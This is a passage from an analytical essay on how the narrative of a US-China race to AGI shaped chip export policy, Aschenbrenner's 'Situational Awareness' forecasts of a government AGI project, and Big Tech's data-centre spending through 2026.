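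Other explanations for the change are less flattering. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy publication, suggests that American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under hardware controls and were looking abroad for growth. Transformer lists the administration's ties to the industry. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. But the same list includes large donors who wanted different things, and the H20 ban came after Nvidia's donation. Money and personal connections probably helped the chip makers be heard, but did not guarantee them the policies they wanted.

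A race for customers is also a much weaker justification for hurrying than a race to AGI. The loser sells fewer chips and models, which hurts its economy but doesn't give the winner power over it. The administration nonetheless kept talking as if it were in a race to AGI, and in domestic policy it still used that language mainly to argue for removing regulation. Axios wrote in June 2025 that Trump and Biden both believed the United States must keep its lead in AI or risk a world dominated by communist China. The two presidents evidently disagreed about the purpose of that lead.

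### Did officials need persuading?

Officials had good reasons to worry about China even without lobbying. The Chinese government announced in its 2017 plan that it wanted to lead the world in AI and use AI to strengthen its armed forces. China had an industrial policy, large technology companies, a big scientific workforce and a huge domestic market to help it pursue these goals. It was also modernising its military, and considering the possible uses of AI was part of an American defence official's job.

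*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) gives some support to this view. It reviews the academic and policy literature and finds that securitisation largely drives talk of an AI cold war, as state actors and policy commentators focus on technologies with both civilian and military uses. *When the Chips are Down* gives companies a much larger role. The two accounts partly overlap because people moved between the groups. For example, Schmidt ran Google before he chaired a government commission, and Matheny went from academic research on existential risk to government.

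Philanthropic funding also connects the groups. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET and RAND, which Transformer lists among the influences on Biden's policy, and had earlier given OpenAI $30 million. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. So Liu was criticising a policy that her publication's funder had helped bring about, which makes her criticism somewhat more credible. But the case against the AGI race narrative relies heavily on a few people. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote *When the Chips are Down*, wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, and co-wrote an article with Kristy Loke in The Wire China arguing that Beijing has not made AGI a national priority.

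Triolo thinks the military case for the controls was weak from the start, since the Chinese companies with the most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the armed forces. That separation is only partly reassuring, because civil-military integration was meant to let the armed forces use civilian research. A company's model could become militarily useful even if the company never dealt with the army.

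Officials had good evidence of China's industrial ambitions and its interest in military AI, but poor evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, which the intelligence agencies had looked for in 2017 and not found. The United States would probably have put some limits on chip sales without any talk of AGI, since it was already restricting individual Chinese companies and, in 2018, a researcher could already foresee the fight over chips. Belief in an AGI race may have made the controls broader, and perhaps brought them forward. It is impossible to say how much broader without the administration's internal papers.

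Some supporters of the controls had understood the danger of a race for years. Triolo notes that in 2017 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, warned that an American-Chinese AI race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By 2024 Amodei was arguing for restricting China's access to chips. Triolo sees this as a reversal, but the two positions can be reconciled. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who is further ahead can take more care, so holding China back could make American AI safer. That requires the leader to spend the extra time on safety, however, and while Anthropic was asking for a bigger lead, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz were telling the government that the United States couldn't risk slowing down.

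## The 2024 essays that predicted a government AGI project

Most of the people who invoked the race with China wanted chip rules, contracts or less regulation. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, went further and predicted that by 2028 the American government would take charge of building AGI, in an effort he called the Project. His 165-page series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, quickly found a wide audience. Within three weeks Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) had reduced it to ten points for general readers. Axios warned that the series relied on lots of speculation, but recommended it as a summary of what people in Silicon Valley were telling each other.

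### From a line on a graph to the Project

In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner extrapolates from OpenAI's earlier models. He compares GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He attributes the improvement to more computing power, more efficient algorithms and "unhobbling", his term for letting a model use abilities it already has, such as by giving it tools or time to reason. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency had each roughly tripled every year. At that pace, they would together multiply a model's effective computing power by 10,000 in four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess is 100,000, about as big a jump as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and his range is 1,000 to 1 million. Reaching 100,000 would require faster growth than in the past.

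Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, which is roughly what he means by AGI. He also said the error bars were large, because developers might run out of training data or end up with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers.

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argued that AI that can do AI research would speed up its own development. A few hundred people do this work at a leading laboratory, and he expected companies to be able to run the equivalent of about 100 million such researchers. These automated researchers would still have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, which he considered the most important obstacle. He therefore assumed that about a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster. At that rate, a decade of algorithmic progress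 would fit into a year and multiply effective computing power by another 100,000. He accepted that the last tenth of a researcher's job might take a couple of extra years to automate, but still expected superintelligence by 2030.

In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that the first country to have superintelligence will dominate the others. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and the coalition lost 31. If superintelligence squeezes a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could even destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them. James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect those weapons directly challenges this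 claim.

Aschenbrenner wrote about what the Chinese Communist Party would do "if and when" it "wakes up to AGI", without claiming that China was already racing. He thought the United States should assume that the party would wake up. China could then compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought security at American laboratories was so poor that stealing their secrets would be trivial.

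*IV. The Project* predicts how the American government would become involved in building AGI. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to become sombre around 2026 or 2027. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that hacks critical systems on its own, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories. The leading laboratories would then "voluntarily" merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected this to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He compared this shift to March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks.

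A long chain of predictions is less likely to come true than any one of them. If AGI, the rapid progress after it, the military advantage, the Chinese effort and the government takeover each had an 80% chance, given the ones before, the chance of all five would be 33%. But the Project could start even if superintelligence would not give anyone a decisive military advantage, because officials would only have to believe that it would, as American officials once believed in the missile gap.

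Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", and that the Project is inevitable, though it may not be good. His definition of the Project is loose enough to include nationalisation, a joint venture, or contracts like those that Boeing and Lockheed Martin have with the Pentagon. He could therefore say his prediction came true if the government and the laboratories formed almost any close relationship.

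### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argues for hurrying partly so that the United States can be careful later. He expects superintelligent systems to be very hard to control, and thinks their developers might need to pause for six months at a critical moment. A country with a two-year lead could pause and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, it would end up four months behind, so he expects it would almost certainly keep going.

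He would also use the lead to negotiate. Once both sides could see that the United States was going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer a share of the peaceful benefits. In return, China would give up its own superintelligence project.

He thinks a treaty before that point would probably collapse, and explained why to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel by comparing it to nuclear arms control. The nuclear powers could safely cut their arsenals from about 60,000 warheads to 10,000, because a country that secretly built 10,000 more would gain little. An agreement to have no warheads at all would have been fragile, because a single bomb would upset it. A freeze just before AGI would be fragile in the same way, because a country that cheated and got three months ahead might win outright.

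Patel objected that a large data centre is visible from space and can't be moved, so other countries could catch a country that cheated and, if necessary, destroy its data centre with a missile. Aschenbrenner replied that this would make the period even more volatile. He thought the United States might have to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its data centres.

Their disagreement bears on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Aschenbrenner mentions both the temptation to break a freeze and the fear that the rival will break it first, but his claim that the race is inevitable holds only if the temptation alone is enough to make a country break the freeze.

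Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, doubts that a government would use its lead to work on safety. To create the Project, officials would have to convince the country that its survival depended on beating China, and then convince the same people that it was safe to slow down. The American missile programme kept growing after satellites showed that the missile gap was in America's favour, which supports Futerman's doubt. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on officials who can do both, and he admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

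### Altman and Amodei

In a July 2024 Washington Post article, Sam Altman also presented AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments. "There is no third option," he wrote (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*). Altman cited China's aim of leading the world by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world. He told Axios (2024) that the government's response so far lacked "the level of seriousness that this warrants".

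Unlike Aschenbrenner, Altman didn't predict that the government would take over. He credited companies, entrepreneurs and academics with the American lead, and asked for help with security, power stations and data centres. This would suit OpenAI much better than Aschenbrenner's plan, under which OpenAI would lose control of its most important work.

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is mostly about what could go right with AI. He later described it, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as an attempt to imagine a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and might compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. But he saw no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain and keep a lead in AI. It would secure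 its own chip supply, limit its adversaries' supply and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries found it better to stop competing.

| | Aschenbrenner | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the claim | A forecast of what the government will do | A choice between two futures | A proposed strategy |
| Role of government | Leads a merged national project | Supports private companies | Joins a coalition that limits rivals' chips |
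| Offer to other countries | Shared benefits if they give up superintelligence projects | A global body, perhaps like the international nuclear agency | Shared benefits for those who support the coalition |

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both propose waiting to make a deal with China until the democracies are clearly ahead. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He mainly objects that nobody yet knows how to control AGI, so the coalition could lose control of what it built even if it won the race. Aschenbrenner and Amodei also worry about control, but they think a lead would allow time to solve the problem.

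The strategy also depends on trusting the coalition's leaders. Current Affairs objects that Amodei divides the world too neatly into good democracies and bad autocracies. Patel raised a similar problem with Aschenbrenner, who thought no company's chief executive should command a superintelligence because he could use it to overthrow the government. Patel said a president could misuse it too, and preferred private companies if progress was slow. Aschenbrenner answered that courts, Congress and the armed forces had restrained American presidents for two centuries, while the laboratories' own safeguards had failed their first test. His point about the laboratories is fair, but no president has ever controlled anything like superintelligence.

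### Whether the prediction was an act

Futerman rejects Aschenbrenner's claim to be describing events and calls the essays performative, meaning that they help bring about the dangerous world they describe. He counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity", and argues that Aschenbrenner presents AI as a matter of US national security, with China as the threat. Officials who accepted that picture would see joint restraint as surrender.

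Futerman also uses Aschenbrenner's own cost estimates against him. If AGI needs a trillion-dollar data centre, perhaps only a government could pay for it, and it would do so only if somebody persuaded it that the nation was in danger. Without that persuasion, AGI might take much longer. This argument has weakened since 2024, because companies have raised enormous sums without a government project.

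Werner (2024) argued in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that China "is an audience too" for the race rhetoric that companies aim at Washington. If Chinese leaders came to believe that second place meant permanent subjugation, they would have good reason to catch up quickly. If they couldn't, they might try to stop everyone else, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips in Taiwan. Werner agrees that AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead, but she argues that the alarm would make sense only if Beijing were fully committed and Washington were falling behind, whereas in 2024 Chinese models were about a year behind American ones.

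Her examples of Chinese reactions are mostly responses to American actions. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry in May 2024. By then, the United States had been limiting chip sales to China for more than a year, which gave China a reason to make its own chips even without predictions that AGI was coming.

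Aschenbrenner evidently thought that public discussion could influence China. He told Patel that he "wouldn't want to wake up the CCP more", and that he probably wouldn't have been discussing the subject if the laboratories had been secure against ordinary industrial espionage. He apparently reasoned that China could already steal whatever it wanted, so publicity would do little extra harm. That would be true if security was the only thing keeping China out of the race, but publicity could do a lot of harm if China wasn't racing because its leaders had not yet thought AGI worth the cost.

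Aschenbrenner's best defence is that governments would reach the same view from the technology alone. Patel suggested that the Allies might not have developed the atomic bomb without a race against Germany and Japan. Aschenbrenner replied that the weapon's destructive power came from the technology, which "will unfold regardless". Even if no one had published an essay about it, no government would let a private company have sole control of a machine that could disable enemy arsenals.

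This argument is persuasive about what would happen if a laboratory built superintelligence, but less so about the years before, when officials would have to act on forecasts. Aschenbrenner treats the date of the Project as open and writes that "earlier seems better", so he had a reason to want officials to believe him soon. He also agreed with Patel that the government could have stayed less involved if AGI had arrived in 2005, when the United States had no serious rival. The technology would have been the same, so the Project must depend partly on what officials think of China.

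He reports that most of his friends in San Francisco had never considered a government project, but found it obvious once he raised it. This could mean that the conclusion follows from what they already believed, or equally that a confident prediction is persuasive when people first hear it.

His account of the atomic bomb partly supports his view. Leo Szilard drafted Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, but the government gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, after the British had concluded that a bomb was possible and more results had come in. The scientists' warnings mattered, but the government moved slowly until it had better evidence. *Situational Awareness* could similarly speed up a government project or make it more hostile to China, even if some project was coming anyway.

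### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024, five months after the essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report, according to MeriTalk. The commission also wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed. It defined AGI more strictly than Aschenbrenner did, as systems that match or surpass people in every cognitive domain.

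The commission gave little evidence that China was racing to build such systems. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its statement that the US and China were "neck and neck". The full sentence refers to a range of important technologies in which sometimes one country leads and sometimes the other, so it could be accurate even if China had no AGI programme. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of Palantir, told Reuters that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power. This is a reason to want AGI first, but it doesn't show that any other country is trying to build it.

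The link to *Situational Awareness* is circumstantial. Aschenbrenner had predicted that officials would ask whether they needed "an AGI Manhattan Project", and the commission proposed nearly the same thing in nearly the same words. The essays were well known by then, and Ivanka Trump had recommended them on social media that autumn. But the commission's job is to warn Congress about China, and Altman had been talking about Manhattan Projects for AI since 2015. Showing that Aschenbrenner changed the commissioners' minds would require drafts, correspondence or testimony from them.

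Congress did not create the programme. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but the new administration and Congress wanted little government intervention in AI, which a government-run crash programme would have required. By the four-step test, the commissioners believed in the race, or at least argued as if they did, but Congress, which controlled the funding, did not do what they asked.

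### How a bid for dominance could backfire

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would let its owner dominate all rivals. If so, an American project would give China a strong reason to attack before it was finished. Rushing would also make the developers more likely to lose control of their system. Even if the project succeeded, a small group of Americans would hold enough power to ignore voters, courts and Congress, which might end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

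They propose instead that the two countries agree not to build superintelligence and check that both are complying. Aschenbrenner's objection about cheating is serious because an agreement would need inspectors or satellites that could spot a secret project early enough for the other side to respond. The faster AI can improve itself, the less time that side would have.

Another warning came from Eric Schmidt of the 2021 commission and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, who had both done a great deal to promote competition with China. In March 2025 they and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that rivals would sabotage one country's attempt to build a superweapon, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on data centres. The three authors call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual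 assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to keep competing, and they recommend making more chips at home and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. But they oppose a bid for dominance, because a huge secret facility would be hard to hide and China would know exactly what to attack. Aschenbrenner expects the same attacks but would answer them with threats of retaliation. He told Patel that the United States should be preparing to sabotage the Chinese project too.

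Deterrence by sabotage has its own problems. During the Cold War, each side could see a missile launch, but it is much harder to tell when an ordinary training run has become a bid for dominance. A government might attack too early because of a false alarm, or too late because the rival had hidden its progress. Sabotage might also just delay the rival's project while convincing the rival that it really was in a race.

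These arguments weaken the case for a large lead. If merging the American laboratories added a year to the country's lead but provoked a Chinese effort that cut it by 18 months, the United States would have six months less to spend on safety than without the merger. Aschenbrenner assumes that China will eventually make a full effort whatever the United States does, so on his view the Project would sacrifice much less of the lead.

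### The predictions in December 2026

Aschenbrenner was better at predicting technology than politics. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, May 2026) found his forecasts with specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. He correctly predicted that developers would improve their models by giving them more computing time while they answered. AI agents now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. His forecast that AI would be able to do a researcher's whole job by the end of 2027 now looks much more reasonable than it did to many readers in 2024.

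His political forecasts have done badly so far, although their deadlines have not all passed.

| What Aschenbrenner predicted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Washington asks for an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027 | An advisory commission asked in 2024, and Congress did not act |
| The leading laboratories merge | They are still separate and competing |
| Congress provides trillions for chips and power | It has not |
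| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | They have not |
| The Project is under way between late 2026 and 2028 | The period has just begun, and there is no such project |
| AI can do an AI researcher's whole job by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence arrives by 2030 | Not yet due |

US chip policy has moved away from his forecast. He praised the export controls and expected officials to treat AGI as a matter of national survival. As Dubach notes, the United States instead relaxed the controls and made commercial deals.

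The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the programme that sounds most like the Project. President Trump ordered it in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, whose laboratories the department inherited. Two dozen organisations agreed to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

But the Genesis Mission is meant to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, not to build AGI. It connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. It doesn't merge the AI companies or move their researchers to a secure site. The companies still decide for themselves when to train a more powerful model and when to release it. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't change that, since its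 commitments are voluntary.

Defence contracts come closer to the loosest version of Aschenbrenner's forecast, in which the Project might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. In summer 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and these companies now sell AI to the armed forces. But the contracts total at most $800 million, less than a thousandth of a trillion dollars, and they pay for military uses of AI rather than a national effort to build superintelligence.

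The prediction of a government project has not fulfilled itself so far. Aschenbrenner could still be right about a sudden change, because he expected the government to do very little until it was nearly too late. The lack of a project by 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a forecast of panic in 2027 or 2028.

He also told Patel that companies might be able to build a trillion-dollar data centre without the government, though it would be "tough". By then he was raising money for an investment fund based on his forecasts, as Lawfare noted, so investors could act on *Situational Awareness* without waiting for Congress.

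## Race predictions and spending on data centres

A prediction of an AI race can help bring one about through investment, even if it persuades no officials. If investors believe it, companies can use the investors' money to build data centres, and rivals who ignored the prediction may respond to the construction.

When investors buy a company's existing shares, the money goes to the sellers rather than into data centres. But the buying pushes up the share price, which lets the company raise more by selling new shares and usually makes it easier to borrow. This mattered little to the largest technology companies at first, because they could pay for data centres from their profits on advertising, software and shopping. By 2026 they were borrowing heavily, so investors' doubts had a real chance of slowing them down.

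### Spending since 2023

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend almost five times as much on capital expenditure (lasting assets such as chips and data centres) in 2026 as they did in 2023. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the companies' filings and earnings calls, rounded and converted to calendar years. The 2026 figures come from guidance that the companies gave investors in late October, collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

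| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 131 | about 220 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | about 170 |
| Total | about 155 | about 250 | about 410 | 720–740 |

The companies don't all count their spending the same way, and not all of it goes on AI. Amazon's total, for example, includes its warehouses. In the third quarter of 2026, about $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent went to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

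Amazon and Meta had both spent less in 2023 than in 2022, so they had probably not been planning the boom all along. The four companies also kept raising their planned spending. Their guidance added up to about $640 billion in January 2026 and at least $720 billion by July.

### The fear of building too little

In July 2024 an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, about the return on the company's AI spending. Pichai answered that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He said that if Alphabet built too much, it would find other uses for the equipment.

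Mark Zuckerberg told Bloomberg the same month that many companies might be overbuilding, but that falling behind would leave a company "out of position" for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. In September 2025 he said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he thought moving too slowly was the greater risk.

Some invented numbers illustrate their reasoning. Suppose a company would waste $50 billion by building a data centre it turns out not to need, and lose $450 billion in future profits by not building one it does need. It should build if it thinks the chance of needing the data centre is above 10%. If somebody convinces the company that falling behind would cost $950 billion, the threshold drops to 5%. An executive can therefore doubt that the boom will last and still sensibly join it, much as Biggs's depositor withdraws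 money from a bank that is probably sound.

Pichai's point about other uses would make building data centres even safer, but it is only partly right. Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that about 65% of its recent infrastructure spending had gone on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, much less than the buildings. If demand took six years to arrive, most of the value of that spending would be lost.

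Neither Pichai nor Zuckerberg said that a rival's spending had forced him to spend, though Zuckerberg's "behind" implies that someone else was ahead. The bluntest remark about rivals comes secondhand from the investor Gavin Baker, who said in 2024 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had often told colleagues he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race. If Page said it, he was describing a prisoner's dilemma. But Page stopped running Alphabet in 2019, and hearsay about a founder is weak evidence of how the company sets its budget.

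### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Sam Altman. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX said they intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately.

OpenAI said that the project would secure American leadership in AI, create hundreds of thousands of jobs and help protect national security. Trump mentioned China as a competitor and said he wanted the technology in the United States. That day's Washington Post carried a full-page advertisement in which Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer.

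The partners had announced an intention to spend $500 billion, but they did not have the money. Elon Musk, a competitor with an obvious motive to criticise them, said so within hours. Such an announcement can still help to raise the money, because a lender is more willing to finance one data centre if it believes that the others will be built, that OpenAI will be around to rent them and that the government wants them to succeed.

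Stargate was also partly a new name for work already under way. Construction had started at its first site, in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024. By September 2025 the first buildings there were running, and OpenAI had announced five more American sites. It said its plans now totalled nearly seven gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion over three years.

The partners also built abroad. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner had asked rhetorically whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. Dubach notes that a Stargate site was under construction there in 2026. The site is meant to reach five gigawatts eventually, but the plan for the third quarter of 2026 was 200 megawatts, 4% of that. Stargate's backers had justified the project as a way to secure American leadership, but by then it was putting some of its most valuable equipment in the Gulf, with the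 US government's permission.

Rivals soon announced large plans of their own. Three days after the White House event, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025 and was planning a data centre big enough to cover a significant part of Manhattan. In early February, Alphabet announced plans to spend $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. Others followed within a year. In *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026) list a three-year, $52 billion plan from the Chinese company Alibaba and 20 billion euros for "AI giga factories" from the European Union. They compare this build-up to the nuclear arms race because countries are adding computing capacity even where its near-term purpose is unclear.

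The timing of these announcements is weaker evidence than it seems for the chain reaction that a self-fulfilling prediction needs. Alphabet and Amazon announce their spending plans at about that time every year, with their results. Microsoft had announced its $80 billion plan on 3 January, before Stargate. Meta can't have planned a $60 billion budget in the three days after Stargate, although it may have published the figure early to avoid looking small. DeepSeek had also released R1 the day before the Stargate announcement, which gave governments and companies another reason to act. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues don't claim that anybody on their list was responding to Stargate.

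### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness LP in 2024 and named it after his essays. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, the fund's thesis was that increasingly powerful AI would require a huge supply of chips, memory, data centres and power stations. The fund would invest in the companies supplying these before other investors realised how much those companies would sell. Its early money came from Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

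The fund had $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025). It bet on power companies and on Bitcoin miners, which already had the electricity connections that data centres need. It reported a return of 439% in the first half of 2026. CNBC put its peak size at $45 billion, while the Financial Times put it at more than $20 billion.

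Much of this growth depended on debt. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. In July some of his largest holdings fell by about 30% as traders worried about AI spending that had yet to pay off. Rival traders worked out what he owned and bet that he would have to sell it. His banks demanded more collateral, he sold shares to raise it, and the sales pushed prices down further. On 30 July the hedge fund Citadel bought most of his public portfolio for at least 10% less than the market price. Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion that month as the troubles at Aschenbrenner's fund dragged down share prices.

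Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". The comparison is a good one, because his rivals' prediction that he would have to sell helped to force him to sell, and some of the shares recovered soon afterwards. But the bank runs that Biggs reviewed mostly brought down banks that were already weak, and the fund's debt was a similar weakness. Without debt, it could have waited for prices to recover.

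The fund survived a 65% loss after fees in the third quarter and was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

In November the fund managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner was discussing new borrowing and another round of fundraising in 2027 (Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*). After Anthropic sold shares to the public that month, about 70% of the portfolio was in public companies and 30% in private ones. The largest holding named in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* was a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, but the fund's filing only shows its holdings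 at the end of September, so Aschenbrenner may have sold before the fall.

### An author with money on the outcome

Aschenbrenner could profit from belief in AGI long before anyone knew whether AGI was coming. Dubach quotes him as saying "if AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x". A forecast is priced in once other investors believe it and have bought accordingly. Someone who bought earlier can sell to these new believers at a profit, and keep the profit even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

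His forecasts therefore need closer scrutiny than those of somebody with nothing to gain, including of what he owned when he made them. The parts that readers can check elsewhere, such as orders for power stations, deserve more weight. His ties to Anthropic also matter. The fund had a stake in the company, and when the fund nearly collapsed he was about to marry the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

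A financial interest does not make a prediction false. The data centres and power shortages Aschenbrenner forecast have arrived. His losses in July came from debt and bad timing, so they are not evidence against his view of the technology. Investing in a forecast is also some evidence that the forecaster believes it, because he loses money if he is wrong, although a fund manager mostly risks other people's money.

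It can also be hard to tell what an investor wants people to believe. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) lists $13.68 billion of positions at the end of March. Put options on AI chip makers, which gain value when the companies' shares fall, made up $8.46 billion of that total. Such filings count options at the value of the underlying shares, so this figure overstates how much Aschenbrenner had at stake. Still, a large part of his portfolio that spring did not simply gain from excitement about AI.

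The fund itself probably paid for very little of the race. It spent most of its money buying shares from existing shareholders rather than from the companies themselves, and even $45 billion is only about 6% of what the four large companies planned to spend in 2026. The essays may have moved far more money by persuading other investors, but nobody has measured this.

Belsunces Gonçalves suggests that this kind of forecast is so good at attracting money because AGI has no agreed definition or date, so its promoters can revise the promise after each disappointment and keep the investment coming. With a narrowly defined product, investors find out fairly soon whether it works, and a failure is hard to recover from. This explanation fits the promise of AGI, but it fits data centres less well, because their owners have to report revenue and cash every three months. In 2026, investors reacted badly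 to those reports.

### Customers, larger models or rivals?

Companies might be building data centres because they believe larger models work better, because they fear what rivals will do with more computing power, or because customers want to use AI. A race prediction could have caused the spending mainly by making companies fear their rivals, though it may also have persuaded investors to fund spending made for the other two reasons.

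If companies were spending to meet customer demand, they would fill new data centres as soon as they opened and build less when orders slowed. If they were spending because they believed in larger models, their budgets would follow research results, and they would keep building even without competitors. A company that feared its rivals would raise its budget after a rival did, even if its own orders had not changed, and would be willing to cut back if everyone else did. Internal forecasts and board papers would be the best evidence of a company's reasons. OpenAI's early emails about catching up with Google's hardware provide such evidence for one small laboratory. For the largest companies' budgets, the public mostly has earnings calls, where executives are trying to reassure shareholders.

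The evidence for customer demand is strong. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company's cloud business, AWS, could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

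However, some of those customers are AI companies that pay with investors' money. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which has been one of its largest cloud customers. When OpenAI rents more computers, Microsoft records it as demand, even if OpenAI could only afford them because its investors believed in a race to AGI. To separate this kind of demand from the rest, analysts would need to know how much comes from customers who pay out of their own earnings.

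Meta is the most useful case because it has no cloud business comparable to those of the other three. It does need computers for its own products, such as its personal agent, Muse, which is expensive to run and which Meta expects to make more than ten times as efficient within a year. But Muse launched only in 2026, and Zuckerberg had already said in 2024 that he would rather build too early than too late. Meta therefore seems to have spent in 2024 and 2025 more because it was betting on larger models, or feared being left behind, than because it had orders to fill.

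Apple heard the same predictions but spent about $13 billion on capital expenditure in its 2025 financial year, less than a fifth of what Meta spent, and later arranged to use Google's models. A rich technology company could evidently stay out of the race to build data centres, at least for a few years. The companies that joined the race must have had a reason beyond the predictions, whether customers, ambition or a greater fear of losing.

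Belief in larger models is the hardest of the three to measure, because companies can use the same chips to train a model and to serve customers, and they rarely publish the split. Fitzgerald searched the October 2026 earnings calls for the word "superintelligence" and found no mentions by Amazon or Google. Their executives may believe in it anyway, but they evidently thought cloud revenue was a better way to justify the spending to shareholders.

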